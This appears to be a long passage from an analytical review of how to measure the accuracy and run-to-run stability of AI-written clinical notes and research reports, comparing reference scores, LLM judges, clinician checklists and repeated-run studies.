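The choice of reference affects the results even when every reference is reasonable. Moramarco and colleagues checked how well automatic scores predicted the time doctors needed to correct a note. BERTScore's correlation with editing time was 0.50 when the reference was the consulting doctor's note, but 0.34 when it was the notes that reviewers made while listening. The number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other correlated more strongly with editing time in both cases, at 0.55 and 0.45.

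*References Matter* (2025) shows the same effect for summaries. The researchers took three datasets in which several people had summarised each document, and ranked a set of summarising systems 100 times, drawing different human summaries as references each time. With one reference per document, the rankings from ROUGE and BLEU agreed only weakly or moderately between draws, so having a different person write the reference could change which system came first. Scores designed to capture meaning gave steadier rankings, and using more references generally brought automatic scores closer to human ratings.

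Using several references is fairer to a text that differs from one expert's choices, but it is no better at measuring how similar two texts are. Software often scores a text against each reference and keeps the best result. If Russell's first note closely resembled one doctor's version and his second resembled another's, both would score well, however much they differed from each other.

### Why judges overlook missing facts

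An LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade texts, could check a note against the transcript without any reference. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice what a note leaves out. They repaired the experts' notes, then made copies with one planted error each. In the main test set, 293 copies were missing a fact and 202 had a fact added or changed. A useful judge should score the damaged copy lower than the repaired original.

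They tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. With ties counted as half, the judges ordered the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration. For omissions, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A Gemini judge had the same weakness with omissions.

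Outside an experiment, a judge sees one note and has no repaired copy to compare it with. The version that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves nothing for the judge to point at. The judge can see an invented symptom in the note, but has to remember an allergy from the transcript to notice that it is missing.

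They replace the search for gaps with a series of lookups. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then decides whether each fact is present in the note. On a held-out set of notes, this put 79% of the omission pairs in the right order, compared with 53% to 65% for the best ordinary judge. The separate decisions mattered more than the list. When an ordinary judge was given a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its accuracy rose only from 57% to 63%.

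A fuller version also grades each fact's importance and flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single long prompt that told the model to list and check the facts itself caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. In the 57 cases where the missing fact still appeared under another heading, the fuller version caught none and the single prompt caught four.

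Averaging the decisions would have lost much of the gain. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because leaving out one fact in about 38 barely changes the percentage. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1% on the held-out notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. A changed dose likewise has little effect on BERTScore, which is also an average.

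Caution about the remedy is warranted because Fox and colleagues designed it, and the physician who agreed with it in all ten disputed cases is one of them. No outside clinician has labelled the omissions. The notes also had one planted error each, whereas real notes can have several, and the cut-offs that worked on these notes didn't work on notes from commercial products. The contrast between additions and omissions is better supported, since it appeared in all eight versions and with a second model family.

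A tester comparing repeated runs therefore shouldn't ask a judge what is missing from Russell's second note. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models saw both the original and the edited document and were still much worse at spotting deletions than insertions. It is safer to check each note's claims one at a time against the other note, which reveals omissions that differ between runs. If all ten notes leave out Russell's nausea, only a list made from the transcript will reveal it.

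### Checklists made by clinicians

In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) had clinicians write such lists by hand. A clinician listens to the recording of a consultation and lists every fact, including trivial ones, then marks each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Because the list is meant to cover everything, its writer doesn't have to decide what belongs in a good note. Other clinicians then compare generated notes with the list, marking each listed fact as present or absent and each statement in the note as correct or incorrect.

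In the main study, three clinicians used these lists to evaluate 20 generated notes. Alpha was 0.74 for whether a fact was present and 0.67 for whether a statement was correct. Moramarco's reviewers, who worked from the recordings without a list, had an alpha of only 0.37 on the number of omissions. The closest equivalent measure with a checklist had an alpha of 0.97, although the two studies used different notes and raters. Two reviewers might also report the same number of omissions but choose different ones, so the alpha of 0.74 is the better guide to agreement about particular facts.

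A shared list could produce agreement simply because every rater inherits its mistakes. Savkov and colleagues checked this by having the raters listen to the recordings afterwards. The raters changed only 3.9% of their decisions about whether statements were correct. Most changes were from incorrect to correct, typically because the note included a detail that the list had missed.

Checklists suit repeated runs. Checking ten notes against a list of average length, 56 facts, produces a grid of 560 marks that shows how many notes contain each fact. The grid tests completeness as well as stability, because it also shows which facts every note omits.

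Raters' mistakes show up in the grid as instability. If all ten notes contain a fact and a tired clinician overlooks it in one, the model seems to have left it out of that note. Having one person mark all ten notes removes differences between raters, but that person can still make mistakes. A second person could check the few facts that matter most.

A model can draft the list of required facts. Fox and colleagues compared a model's lists with their own for 27 consultations they had written themselves, and the model had found 646 of their 650 facts. But its lists had about 42 required facts per consultation instead of 24, so a note could look incomplete only because the model's standard was too demanding. The researchers had to separate core facts from background before using the lists.

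### Disagreement about what matters

People agree much better on whether a fact is in a note than on whether it needs to be there. In the checklist study, alpha for importance was 0.52, and it fell to 0.39 for one pair of clinicians. In a published example, two doctors made lists for the same patient, who had a swollen elbow. One marked the fact that the patient had first noticed the problem in the shower as critical, and the other marked it as irrelevant.

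Language models have the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues had two generations of one company's model grade the same 171 possible errors as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models chose the same grade 66% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18. Like alpha, kappa corrects the observed agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

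Calculating back from 0.18 gives a chance agreement of about 59%, which is high because both models used some grades far more often than others. Their disagreements also tended to go in one direction. Of the 52 errors that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

The researchers then wrote a rubric that classes an error as critical if it could plausibly change what the next clinician does or create a safety risk, supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence. Using this rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 possible errors. This result isn't cleanly comparable with the earlier one, because the models and most of the items changed along with the instructions. On the items that one model graded under both sets of instructions, the rubric raised its share of critical grades from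 51% to 64%. Even if the rubric improved agreement, the grades may be no closer to what a clinician would decide.

In a small clinical check, a clinician from outside the team graded 12 findings with the rubric, matching the existing grades on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. One of the researchers, a physician, graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching 14 and differing by no more than one grade on the rest. The same physician also reviewed ten facts that the automatic checker had treated as critical. One seemed critical on a quick first pass, and six did after a second look with more context.

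A tester can't remove this kind of disagreement, but can keep it from distorting a comparison between runs. If clinicians decide how important each fact is before anyone generates the notes, the same standard applies to all ten runs. The model might have passed or failed on other facts if the clinicians had decided differently, but a change of mind halfway through the grading couldn't be mistaken for a change in the model.

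### Grading whole texts

Research reports are often too long for complete checklists, and qualities such as insight can't be broken down into facts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore used direct ratings in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*. They collected 640 reports from four research systems, with a median length of about 9,610 tokens, and scored them for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. Research teams then competed to predict the scores automatically.

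Only the readability scores came entirely from people. Two annotators rated each report from 0 to 10, and a third stepped in when they differed too much. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.76, which by the earlier formula implies about 0.61 for one annotator. For the other three qualities, a language model drafted the scores and people revised them where they saw fit. Some of the model's preferences may have remained after the revision, and an automatic method could be rated better for sharing them.

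The best entry had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the overall scores, and it chose the better of two reports 78% of the time. No entry exceeded 0.52 for readability. This low figure fits the suspicion about model-drafted scores, but the best result for following instructions was only 0.54, so the drafting can't be the whole explanation.

Direct rating can also show whether people still write better notes than software. In a study led by Ashok Reddy and published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, three people and eleven AI programs wrote notes for each case, and six raters scored them (UW Medicine, 2026). According to The Hospitalist, the AI notes scored worse on all ten aspects of quality, with especially large gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

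Grades are a weak measure of stability, because ten reports could all earn the same grade while citing different sources and reaching different conclusions. Different grades for two runs suggest that something changed, provided the raters are consistent enough.

Expert readers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. Unlike the LLM judges, the physicians were no worse at spotting omissions than wrong statements.

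### Cost and coverage

Savkov and colleagues paid their clinicians £70 an hour. Writing a checklist for a ten-minute consultation took about an hour, reading someone else's took five minutes, and marking a note took 15 minutes. At those rates, grading ten notes for one consultation would take about three hours and 35 minutes and cost £250. Grading the 112 transcripts that Carandang and colleagues used would take about 400 hours and cost £28,000 for each model tested.

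Comparing the notes in pairs would take about as long as grading them against a checklist if each comparison took five minutes, which is a guess. The difference grows with the number of runs, since twenty notes need 20 checklist gradings but 190 pairwise comparisons.

| Standard | Expert work for ten runs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 45 comparisons per rater | Changes in meaning between runs | Errors that all runs share |
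| One reference | One note, which may already exist | Departures from one expert's account | Facts that the expert left out or got wrong |
| Several references | One note per expert | Content that most experts include | Differences between runs that each resemble some expert's note |
| Checklist from the source | An hour to write, then 15 minutes per note | Facts that a run includes, omits or changes | Facts missing from the list, and poor writing |
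| Direct rating | One reading per note and rater | Weak analysis, poor organisation, hard-to-read prose | Different content of equal quality |

Automated checking cost Fox and colleagues about five cents a note with a single long prompt, and about three times that with their full fact-by-fact checker when several notes shared one list. Repeated runs of one consultation always share a list, so the lower shared-list price applies. A sensible compromise is for a model to draft the list and mark the grid while clinicians concentrate on the critical facts and apparent contradictions. The low detection rates are a reason for clinicians to also check a sample of the notes the model passes.

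Reference notes are attractive mainly because datasets often already include them. Comparing runs with a reference note can reveal a system that has gone badly wrong. But both the model and the doctors found many discrepancies in such notes, so they are a poor basis for fine distinctions.

### How much do experts differ on the same case?

A score for agreement between runs is easier to interpret when compared with the same score for experts. If two doctors who hear the same consultation share 70% of their claims, it would be odd to demand 95% agreement from two runs of a model.

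The checklist study comes close to providing this figure. Two clinicians listened to the same ten consultations and tried to list every fact. On average, 93.7% of the first clinician's items also appeared in the second's lists, but only 78.3% of the second's appeared in the first's, probably because the second recorded more detail. If the items match one for one, these percentages imply a Jaccard index of about 0.74. Ordinary notes probably overlap less, since each doctor also decides what to omit.

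The spread can be much wider. *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment* had medical scribes, who write notes on a doctor's behalf, document the same video of a consultation. All had at least a year of experience, yet the longest note was almost three times as long as the shortest, and the notes included different elements. If length is roughly proportional to the number of claims, the index for those two notes could be little more than a third even if the long note contained everything in the short one.

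Human summaries of the same document also vary a great deal. *References Matter* reports average ROUGE-L scores of only 25 to 29 out of 100 when each was compared with those by other people. The summaries were very short, so a few different choices could remove most of the overlap. Summaries by different language models were more alike than those by different people. A model's runs may therefore look stable by human standards simply because models write alike.

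Testers who use experts as a standard for a model should give both the same cases and score both sets of write-ups with the same method. An index of 0.74 for exhaustive lists can't be compared with one for selective notes, let alone with a BERTScore. Two doctors also differ in training and habits, so they are more like two models than two runs of one model. The closer human equivalent of repeated runs would be one doctor writing up the same recording twice, a few weeks apart, as the video coders did.

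Even a well-matched human standard can justify only some of the differences. Moramarco and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about omissions to style, since some doctors write down nearly everything and others only the most important facts. A model can fairly have similar freedom over whether to mention Russell's groin pain, but not over which dose it states.

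## What have repeated runs shown for clinical notes?

The two main repeated-run tests of clinical notes measured different things, so a single set of notes could produce both of their seemingly contradictory results. In the first, ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes about each patient, and only 53% of the facts that experts wanted were correct in all three. In the second, Carandang and colleagues had twelve models write ten notes per patient, and every model scored above 96% for agreement between runs.

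### Fourteen patients, three notes each

Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, staged 14 consultations with people trained to play patients, whose problems ranged from pneumonia to a breast mass. They pasted each transcript into ChatGPT-4 three times with the instruction "generate a clinical note in SOAP format for the following", which gave them 42 notes. SOAP is a standard layout that covers what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination and tests show (objective), the assessment and the plan.

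Clinical experts used the transcript and the role-play script to list the facts each note should contain. Two raters then marked each fact in each note as correct, missing or wrong. The researchers also counted additions, which were statements with no basis in the transcript.

The notes had an average of 23.6 errors per case. This is probably the average per note, because the lowest and highest figures for a case, 5.7 and 64.7, look like averages over its three notes. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors, additions 10.5% and incorrect facts 3.2%. Some of the errors were serious. Those for the pneumonia patient included omitting the recommendation to admit them to hospital and recording a regular heart rate when it was too fast. For a patient with heart failure, ChatGPT-4 added that they weren't taking their medication as prescribed, although nobody had mentioned this.

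The share of errors that are omissions depends heavily on how people look for errors. Fox and colleagues compared published checks of AI-written notes and found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors, with Kernberg's study the highest. In their own census, which used a strict panel of models, the share was 23.1%. A checklist of expected facts is good at revealing omissions, so Kernberg's 86.3% reflects the method as well as ChatGPT-4.

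### What "correct in all three" measures

The 53% is an average over the 14 cases, with individual cases ranging from 22% to 79%. Nearly 30% of the facts were correct in only one or two of the three notes, and the remaining 17% or so were correct in none.

This means that 53% understates the stability of the notes. If all three notes omit a fact, they agree about it, even though they are all incomplete. Counting those facts too, about 70% had the same status in all three notes. For each of the other 30%, two notes match and the third differs, so one of the three possible pairs agrees. Any two notes about the same patient therefore agreed on about

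$$0.53 + 0.17 + \frac{0.30}{3} = 0.80$$

of the facts. This treats a fact as simply right or not, so two notes that get it wrong in different ways count as agreeing.

Chance agreement is high because most facts were correct in most notes. The figures imply that an average note had between 63% and 73% of its facts right. At the midpoint, the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.435. The observed disagreement is 0.20, so Krippendorff's alpha is about 1 − 0.20/0.435, or 0.54, far below the levels researchers usually want from human coders.

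Kernberg and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that "the model is not making the same errors repeatedly". In an average note, 27% to 37% of the facts were wrong or missing, including the 17% that were wrong or missing in all three notes. Roughly half of the failures in any one note therefore also occurred in the other two. Clinicians could learn to check for these repeated failures, but would find it hard to know where to look for the rest, which vary between notes.

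Accuracy also varied between the parts of a note. The median share of correct facts was 86.9% for examinations and test results, 63.8% for the history of the current illness and 66.9% for the assessment and plan. The share of facts that were correct in all three notes was lower for longer transcripts and longer lists of facts. The evidence for this is weak, with only 14 cases and p-values of 0.05. But the pattern fits a contrast Kernberg and colleagues draw with an earlier study, in which ChatGPT-4 gave completely consistent answers to single-sentence questions about liver and bile duct conditions.

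The researchers also rated each note's overall quality on the PDQI-9, a scale from 9 to 45. The average was 29.7, and scores for the same patient's notes varied. One researcher did all the scoring, and the scale can be very unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note correlated at only 0.07. The fact-by-fact results are stronger evidence that the notes differed, although Kernberg and colleagues don't report how well their two raters agreed on the facts.

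### Three notes from one conversation

Kernberg and colleagues opened a new chat for each patient but requested all three notes in that chat. The three notes are therefore not independent runs, and the study isn't a clean test of intra-prompt stability.

It is hard to tell which way this biased the results. The model may have copied from its earlier notes, which would make them look too stable. It may also have taken a repeated request as a sign that the user wanted something different, which would make them look too variable. Copying can't fully explain the results, because the three notes for some patients differed in length by nearly 50%. The researchers also report significant differences between the three versions. If this means that the first, second and third notes differed systematically, the order of the requests affected the notes, which couldn't happen in independent runs.

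*Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* used a better procedure, putting 79 questions to each AI platform five times in new browser sessions with the cache and cookies cleared. Two experts then read all five answers to each question together and judged whether they would leave a patient with the same understanding. Using separate sessions for the clinical notes would have required 42 chats instead of 14, which is little extra work.

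The study does have an advantage over tests at temperature 0, because its notes came from the same temperature setting a doctor pasting a transcript into ChatGPT would have had. ChatGPT's users couldn't change the temperature.

### Ten notes from each of twelve models

Carandang and colleagues tried to remove as much randomness as they could by setting the temperature to 0 and, where the service allowed it, using two other settings that restrict the model to its most likely tokens. They ran the two OpenAI models through OpenAI's service and the other ten through Amazon's Bedrock. Producing all 13,440 notes took about 36 hours.

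These are the results for ten of the twelve models. Each figure is a median over the 112 transcripts, and the last two columns are BERTScores out of 100.

| Model | Identical pairs of notes | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 100 | 85.9 |
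| Mistral Small | 62.2% | 100 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.2% | 96.3 | 86.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.4% | 96.1 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |

The percentages in the first column are easier to understand as numbers of identical notes. Llama 70B's 80% means that nine notes were identical and one was different. A rate of 62.2% means that 28 of the 45 pairs were identical, which is only possible if eight notes were the same and the other two differed from those eight and from each other. GPT-4o's 0% means that all ten notes about a typical patient were different.

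A lower rate can fit more than one grouping of the notes. Llama 405B's 22.2% represents ten identical pairs, which could come from five identical notes and five unique ones, or from groups of four, three and two identical notes plus one unique note.

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, typically wrote the same note ten times, but its notes were the least similar to the experts'. The most similar notes came from GPT-4o mini, which typically never repeated a note. A hospital that selected a model by repetition rate alone could therefore choose the one whose notes are least like a clinician's.

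Carandang and colleagues write that the three models with perfect scores produced exactly the same output in every run. The median of 100% and interquartile range of zero in their table show this for at least about three-quarters of the transcripts, but the outputs for the rest could have varied.

Carandang and colleagues also point out that smaller models often had higher repetition rates than larger ones from the same company. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with a rate of 35.6% compared with 80% for the 70B version. The servers may also explain some of the differences, because rounding depends on how each provider batches requests. The ranking therefore compares hosting arrangements as well as models. The researchers recommend that hospitals run Llama 70B or Mistral Small on their own computers to protect patients' data, but the repetition rates there could differ from those on Bedrock.

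### Did the notes keep the same meaning?

Carandang and colleagues conclude that the notes' meaning stayed relatively consistent even when the wording changed. For five of the twelve models, the evidence is a median similarity of 100. But typically more than half of the pairs of notes from these models were identical, which guarantees a median of 100 however much the other pairs differed.

Another possible problem is that some of Mistral Small's notes seem to have received a perfect similarity score even though they differed, most likely because they differed only after the encoder's 512-token limit. The model's rate of identical pairs had an interquartile range of 33.3 points, which implies a lower quartile of no more than 46.7%, or 21 identical pairs. For transcripts at that level, the median pair is not identical, yet the lower quartile for similarity was still 100.

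The other seven models give better evidence about meaning, because exact repetition didn't determine their medians. Notes from repeated runs of the same model scored 96 to 98 against each other, but only 84 to 87 against the expert's note for the same patient. Some of the similarity between runs is bound to come from style. Comparing the notes with those for other patients would show how much, but Carandang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

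The table also gives good reason to doubt their suggestion that the similarity score could measure stability on its own. Llama 3B and Mistral Small both score 100, but one typically wrote ten identical notes, while the other wrote two that differed from the rest and would need checking in a clinic.

### Was Llama 70B the most reliable?

Carandang and colleagues rank Llama 70B first overall because its median similarity between runs was perfect and its notes were highly similar to the experts' notes. But four models had notes closer to the experts', and three had higher rates of exact repetition. Claude 3.5 Haiku matched or beat Llama 70B on both measures of stability but ranked lower because its similarity to the experts' notes was 85.6, compared with 85.9 for Llama 70B.

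That difference is too small to matter. The interquartile range across transcripts was about 1 point for Haiku and 1.3 for Llama 70B, so scores varied far more between transcripts than between the two models. Notes also get a higher BERTScore when they match the expert's style, and the experts' notes contain errors and gaps. Llama 70B may be a sensible choice for a hospital that wants to keep data on its own computers, but the results don't show that its notes were safer or more accurate than Haiku's.

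No clinician rated any of the 13,440 notes. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest expert evaluation as future work. Because some models often repeat a note exactly, a clinician would have far fewer notes to read from those models. For a typical transcript, the clinician would have to read only two different notes from Llama 70B and three from Mistral Small, but all ten from GPT-4o.

### The comparison with an earlier score of 60.8

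To show that the notes were good, Carandang and colleagues compare their BERTScores of 80 and above with 60.8, which they give as the BERTScore of the best system in an earlier study. But 60.8 is the average of that system's ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT (another automatic score for generated text). It comes from *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023*, by Giorgi, Toma and colleagues (2023), who entered a competition to generate notes from the same collection of consultations.

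The GPT-4 system's average of 60.8 is lower than its BERTScore alone would be. The team reports only the average for that system. For their other system, a smaller model trained on the competition's notes, the three scores were 61.7, 70.7 and 41.5, with an average of 57.9.

Even the two BERTScores wouldn't be comparable. *Overview of the MEDIQA-Chat 2023 Shared Tasks* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the competition used the DeBERTa encoder. Carandang and colleagues probably used RoBERTa-large, the default in the Hugging Face version. If so, the median of 80.5 for Llama 1B would be below the usual 83 for unrelated sentences, although whole notes may have a different baseline.

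Giorgi and colleagues also asked three doctors on their team to choose between the notes for 20 consultations. Across the 60 judgements, the doctors preferred GPT-4's note 24 times, the expert's note 23 times and the smaller model's note once, with 12 ties. These doctors therefore liked GPT-4's notes about as much as the experts', despite its seemingly poor score of 60.8. But the doctors disagreed with each other. A heart surgeon preferred GPT-4's note in 14 of the 20 cases, while the two family doctors more often preferred the expert's.

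### How both results can be true

Kernberg's study gives enough figures to estimate what BERTScore those notes would have received. An average note got about 68% of the listed facts right, and two notes about the same patient disagreed on about 20% of the list. Each note would therefore have about 10% of the list that the other lacked, and the two would share about 58%, or about 85% of the facts in either note.

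Suppose that the shared facts have the same wording and that all facts take up about the same number of words. If matching words score 1 and words with no real counterpart score 0.8, as in the earlier invented example, the BERTScore is

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.97.$$

So notes that disagree on one fact in five could score 97 out of 100, about the same as GPT-4o's notes in the later study. Differences in wording would lower the score somewhat, and the 0.8 is only an illustration. Even so, a score of 97 can't rule out the kind of variation that Kernberg and colleagues found.

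The notes themselves probably differed in stability too. Kernberg and colleagues used a chatbot at its normal setting, while Carandang and colleagues used temperature 0. When Llama 1B writes ten identical notes, a checklist will show no change in any fact. The later prompt also listed the headings the models could use, whereas the earlier one asked only for a SOAP note.

The two studies used different settings and different scoring, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap. Marking the later notes against a checklist of facts would answer this. If GPT-4o's ten notes agreed on nearly every fact, the settings or the model would explain most of the gap, but if they disagreed on a fifth of the facts, the high BERTScores would have been misleading.

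I would expect the answer to depend on the model.

### Newer models and steady averages

Both studies used models that are now old, and some of their successors can't be tested at temperature 0. More recent evidence about clinical text comes mainly from answers to questions and consists mostly of averages.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions using four sets of treatment guidelines. The models had to back up each claim with a word-for-word quotation from the guidelines. The researchers measured the percentage of claims that had a genuine quotation which fully supported them. They then repeated the whole test twice with the same questions and settings. These are some of the results:

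| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.2% | 12.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.3% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.0% | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 69.0% | 69.6% |

The gap between a model's best and worst rounds ranged from 1.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini to 8.5 for GPT-5.4 mini. These differences were large enough to change the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 1.5 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the first round and 9.5 behind in the second.

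Some of this variation may come from something other than the answering models. In each round, another language model identified the claims and judged whether the quotations supported them. Ten of the 14 models had their lowest score in the first round. If each model's lowest score were equally likely to fall in any of the three rounds, independently of the other models, the chance of at least ten falling in the first would be about one in 250. Something common to all the models, such as the judge, may therefore have changed between rounds.

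GPT-4.1 mini looks the most stable, but Zhang and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell whether it supported the same claims each time. Its percentages correspond to about 75, 70 and 73 claims in the three rounds, which could have come from mostly the same questions or mostly different ones.

For clinical notes, it matters whether errors affect the same patients in every run or different ones, and the average error rate doesn't show which. Suppose a model writes notes for 100 patients and, over repeated runs, gets the dose wrong in an average of ten notes per run. If the same ten patients are affected each time, something about their consultations is probably causing the problem, and an engineer can look for it. If each note instead has an independent 10% chance of a wrong dose, any patient could be affected in the next run, and about 27 of the 100 will have had at least one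 wrong note after three runs.

Giorgi and colleagues found even less variation between runs. They ran their GPT-4 system three times at a temperature of 0.2, and the standard deviation of its average score was below 0.1 points. But each average covered 20 notes. If the scores of individual notes vary independently, averaging 20 of them divides the standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5, so the scores of single notes could have had a standard deviation of more than 0.4 points. That is still small, but changing a dose in a note could change its score by even less.

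When Ben Abacha and colleagues reran the teams' code from that competition, some entries gave exactly the same results. They classed others as unstable because of components such as calls to hosted models. One of the unstable entries used GPT-4 and came third at summarising short conversations.

### Commercial note-writing products

Hospitals and clinics mostly use finished products, known as AI scribes, that listen to the consultation and write the note. No published test seems to have played the same recording to one of these products several times and compared the notes. Existing evaluations measure other things. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, for example, compares six products on standard audio files, and its findings apply to a single point in time.

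Fox and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to a repeated test when they obtained two notes per consultation from one of their three products, each with a different template. The two templates averaged almost the same number of verified errors per note, 0.447 and 0.461. Like the steady averages, these figures don't show whether the errors occurred in the same consultations. Even a comparison by consultation would measure the effect of the template as well as the variation between runs.

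Results from transcripts may underestimate how much an AI scribe's notes vary. Kernberg's and Carandang's teams both gave the models a finished transcript, so every run started from the same words. A scribe has to transcribe the speech first. If it transcribes "five" as "fifteen" in one run, the note can be wrong even if the language model makes no mistakes. Testers could save the transcript from each run, where the product allows it, to see whether a difference came from the speech recognition or the language model.

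Repeated runs are difficult in practice. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested had to receive the audio in real time, so ten runs of a ten-minute consultation would take 100 minutes. The researchers had no version number for any of the products, and most of the notes dated from August 2026 but others from June. A tester who spread the runs over several weeks might be comparing two versions of the software.

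The checking would also need a repeated-run test. Fox and colleagues ran their panel of models only once, at temperature 1.0, and warn that they haven't measured how much its verdicts vary. If the panel flagged an error in one of Russell's notes and not in another, the notes might differ, or the panel might have given different verdicts on the same sentence. Running the panel twice on the same notes would show how often its verdicts change.

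*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* cites draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that recommends testing both properties in AI-enabled medical software. But many scribes are not covered by the rules for medical devices. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a product that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but a supplier can calculate that rate from one note per consultation, without checking whether a second note would contain the same errors.

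## Is variation a fault when many answers are acceptable?

If two notes about Russell give different doses, at least one must be wrong. But an open question about a large subject can have many acceptable answers. Two reports on current threats to computer security could discuss different attacks and cite different sources, and both could be entirely true. Low agreement between them might mean that the software is unreliable, or only that it had a lot of material to choose from.

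### Ten reports on one question

Pykälä and Kaski collected ten cybersecurity reports from Google's research agent in April 2026. The reports were similar in size, with 4,837 to 6,152 words and 66 to 101 cited web addresses each, but they shared little content. The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for named entities, or about 35 of the roughly 162 in each report. For cited addresses, it was just over 0.01, which means that two reports with 79 addresses each would share only one or two.

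Pykälä and Kaski also linked each mention of an entity to the citation that followed it. A typical pair of reports shared four of these links out of 678. Even when two reports mentioned the same hacking group, they usually cited different pages for it. The test is strict, because two web addresses can lead to the same document, or to different documents that support the same claim.

More runs kept adding new material. The researchers counted how many distinct entities had appeared after one report, after two, and so on, and averaged the counts over 1,000 random orderings of the reports. For most kinds of entity, the count was still rising in nearly a straight line at the tenth report, whereas it would have levelled off if the reports had drawn on one limited set.

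The overlap figures also imply a minimum for the total. Let $n_i$ be the number of reports that mention entity i. These numbers add up to about 10 × 162 = 1,620. The 45 pairs of reports have about 45 × 35 = 1,575 matches between them, which makes the sum of the squares $n_i^2$ about 2 × 1,575 + 1,620 = 4,770. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the number of distinct entities is at least

$$\frac{\left(\sum n_i\right)^2}{\sum n_i^2} = \frac{1620^2}{4770} \approx 550.$$

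If the medians are close to the averages, a reader of one report saw at most about 30% of the entities in the ten reports.

### Why some kinds of entity recur more than others

Pykälä and Kaski think that hacking groups recurred more than security products because there are fewer to choose from, and some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose each report picks m items at random from P equally suitable ones. Two reports will share m²/P items on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about

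$$J \approx \frac{m}{2P - m}.$$

The index is 0.5 when the software picks eight hacking groups at random from a pool of 12, but 0.02 when it picks eight products at random from a pool of 200. A single figure for a whole report therefore depends heavily on the kinds of item the report contains. The overall 0.12 mostly reflects products, techniques and other large classes, because they supply most of the items.

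The study covers one system, one question and one subject, so reports from other systems or on other topics may overlap more or less. It also can't separate variation in the search from variation in the writing, because the search results can change between runs and Google's service doesn't let a tester hold them constant.

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, came closer to separating them. They built their own agent on a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and ran each of 20 questions ten times. At temperature 1, two reports of equal size would have shared about 17% of their findings and 38% of their sources. The equivalent figures for Google's agent are about 21% of entities and 2% of web addresses. The steadier search may explain why the sources overlapped so much more, but the questions also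 differed. Zhai's questions had checkable answers, which probably left fewer pages worth citing.

Their other experiment suggests how reports come to differ. They raised the temperature for one part of the agent at one step and kept it at 0 everywhere else. Two reports shared about 14% of their findings on average when the randomness came in the first step, and about 40% when it came in the third. The first search affects what the agent reads, which affects what it looks for next.

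### Length is cheap to measure but easy to misread

Length is the easiest way to compare runs because counting words requires no expert, reference text or LLM judge. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built VOLTBench, a benchmark based on length. They gave models the same writing instruction five times, for texts of 5 to 500 sections, and divided the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean.

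At worst, the standard deviation for LongWriter-8B, a model trained specifically to write long texts, was 103% of its mean length. For a sense of scale, four texts of 1,000 words and one of 7,000 have a mean of 2,200 and a standard deviation of 2,400, or 109% of the mean. These are some of the results for a task that asked for 100 sections, or about 20,000 words:

| Model | Mean length in words | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
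|---|---|---|
| Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 55.5% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% |
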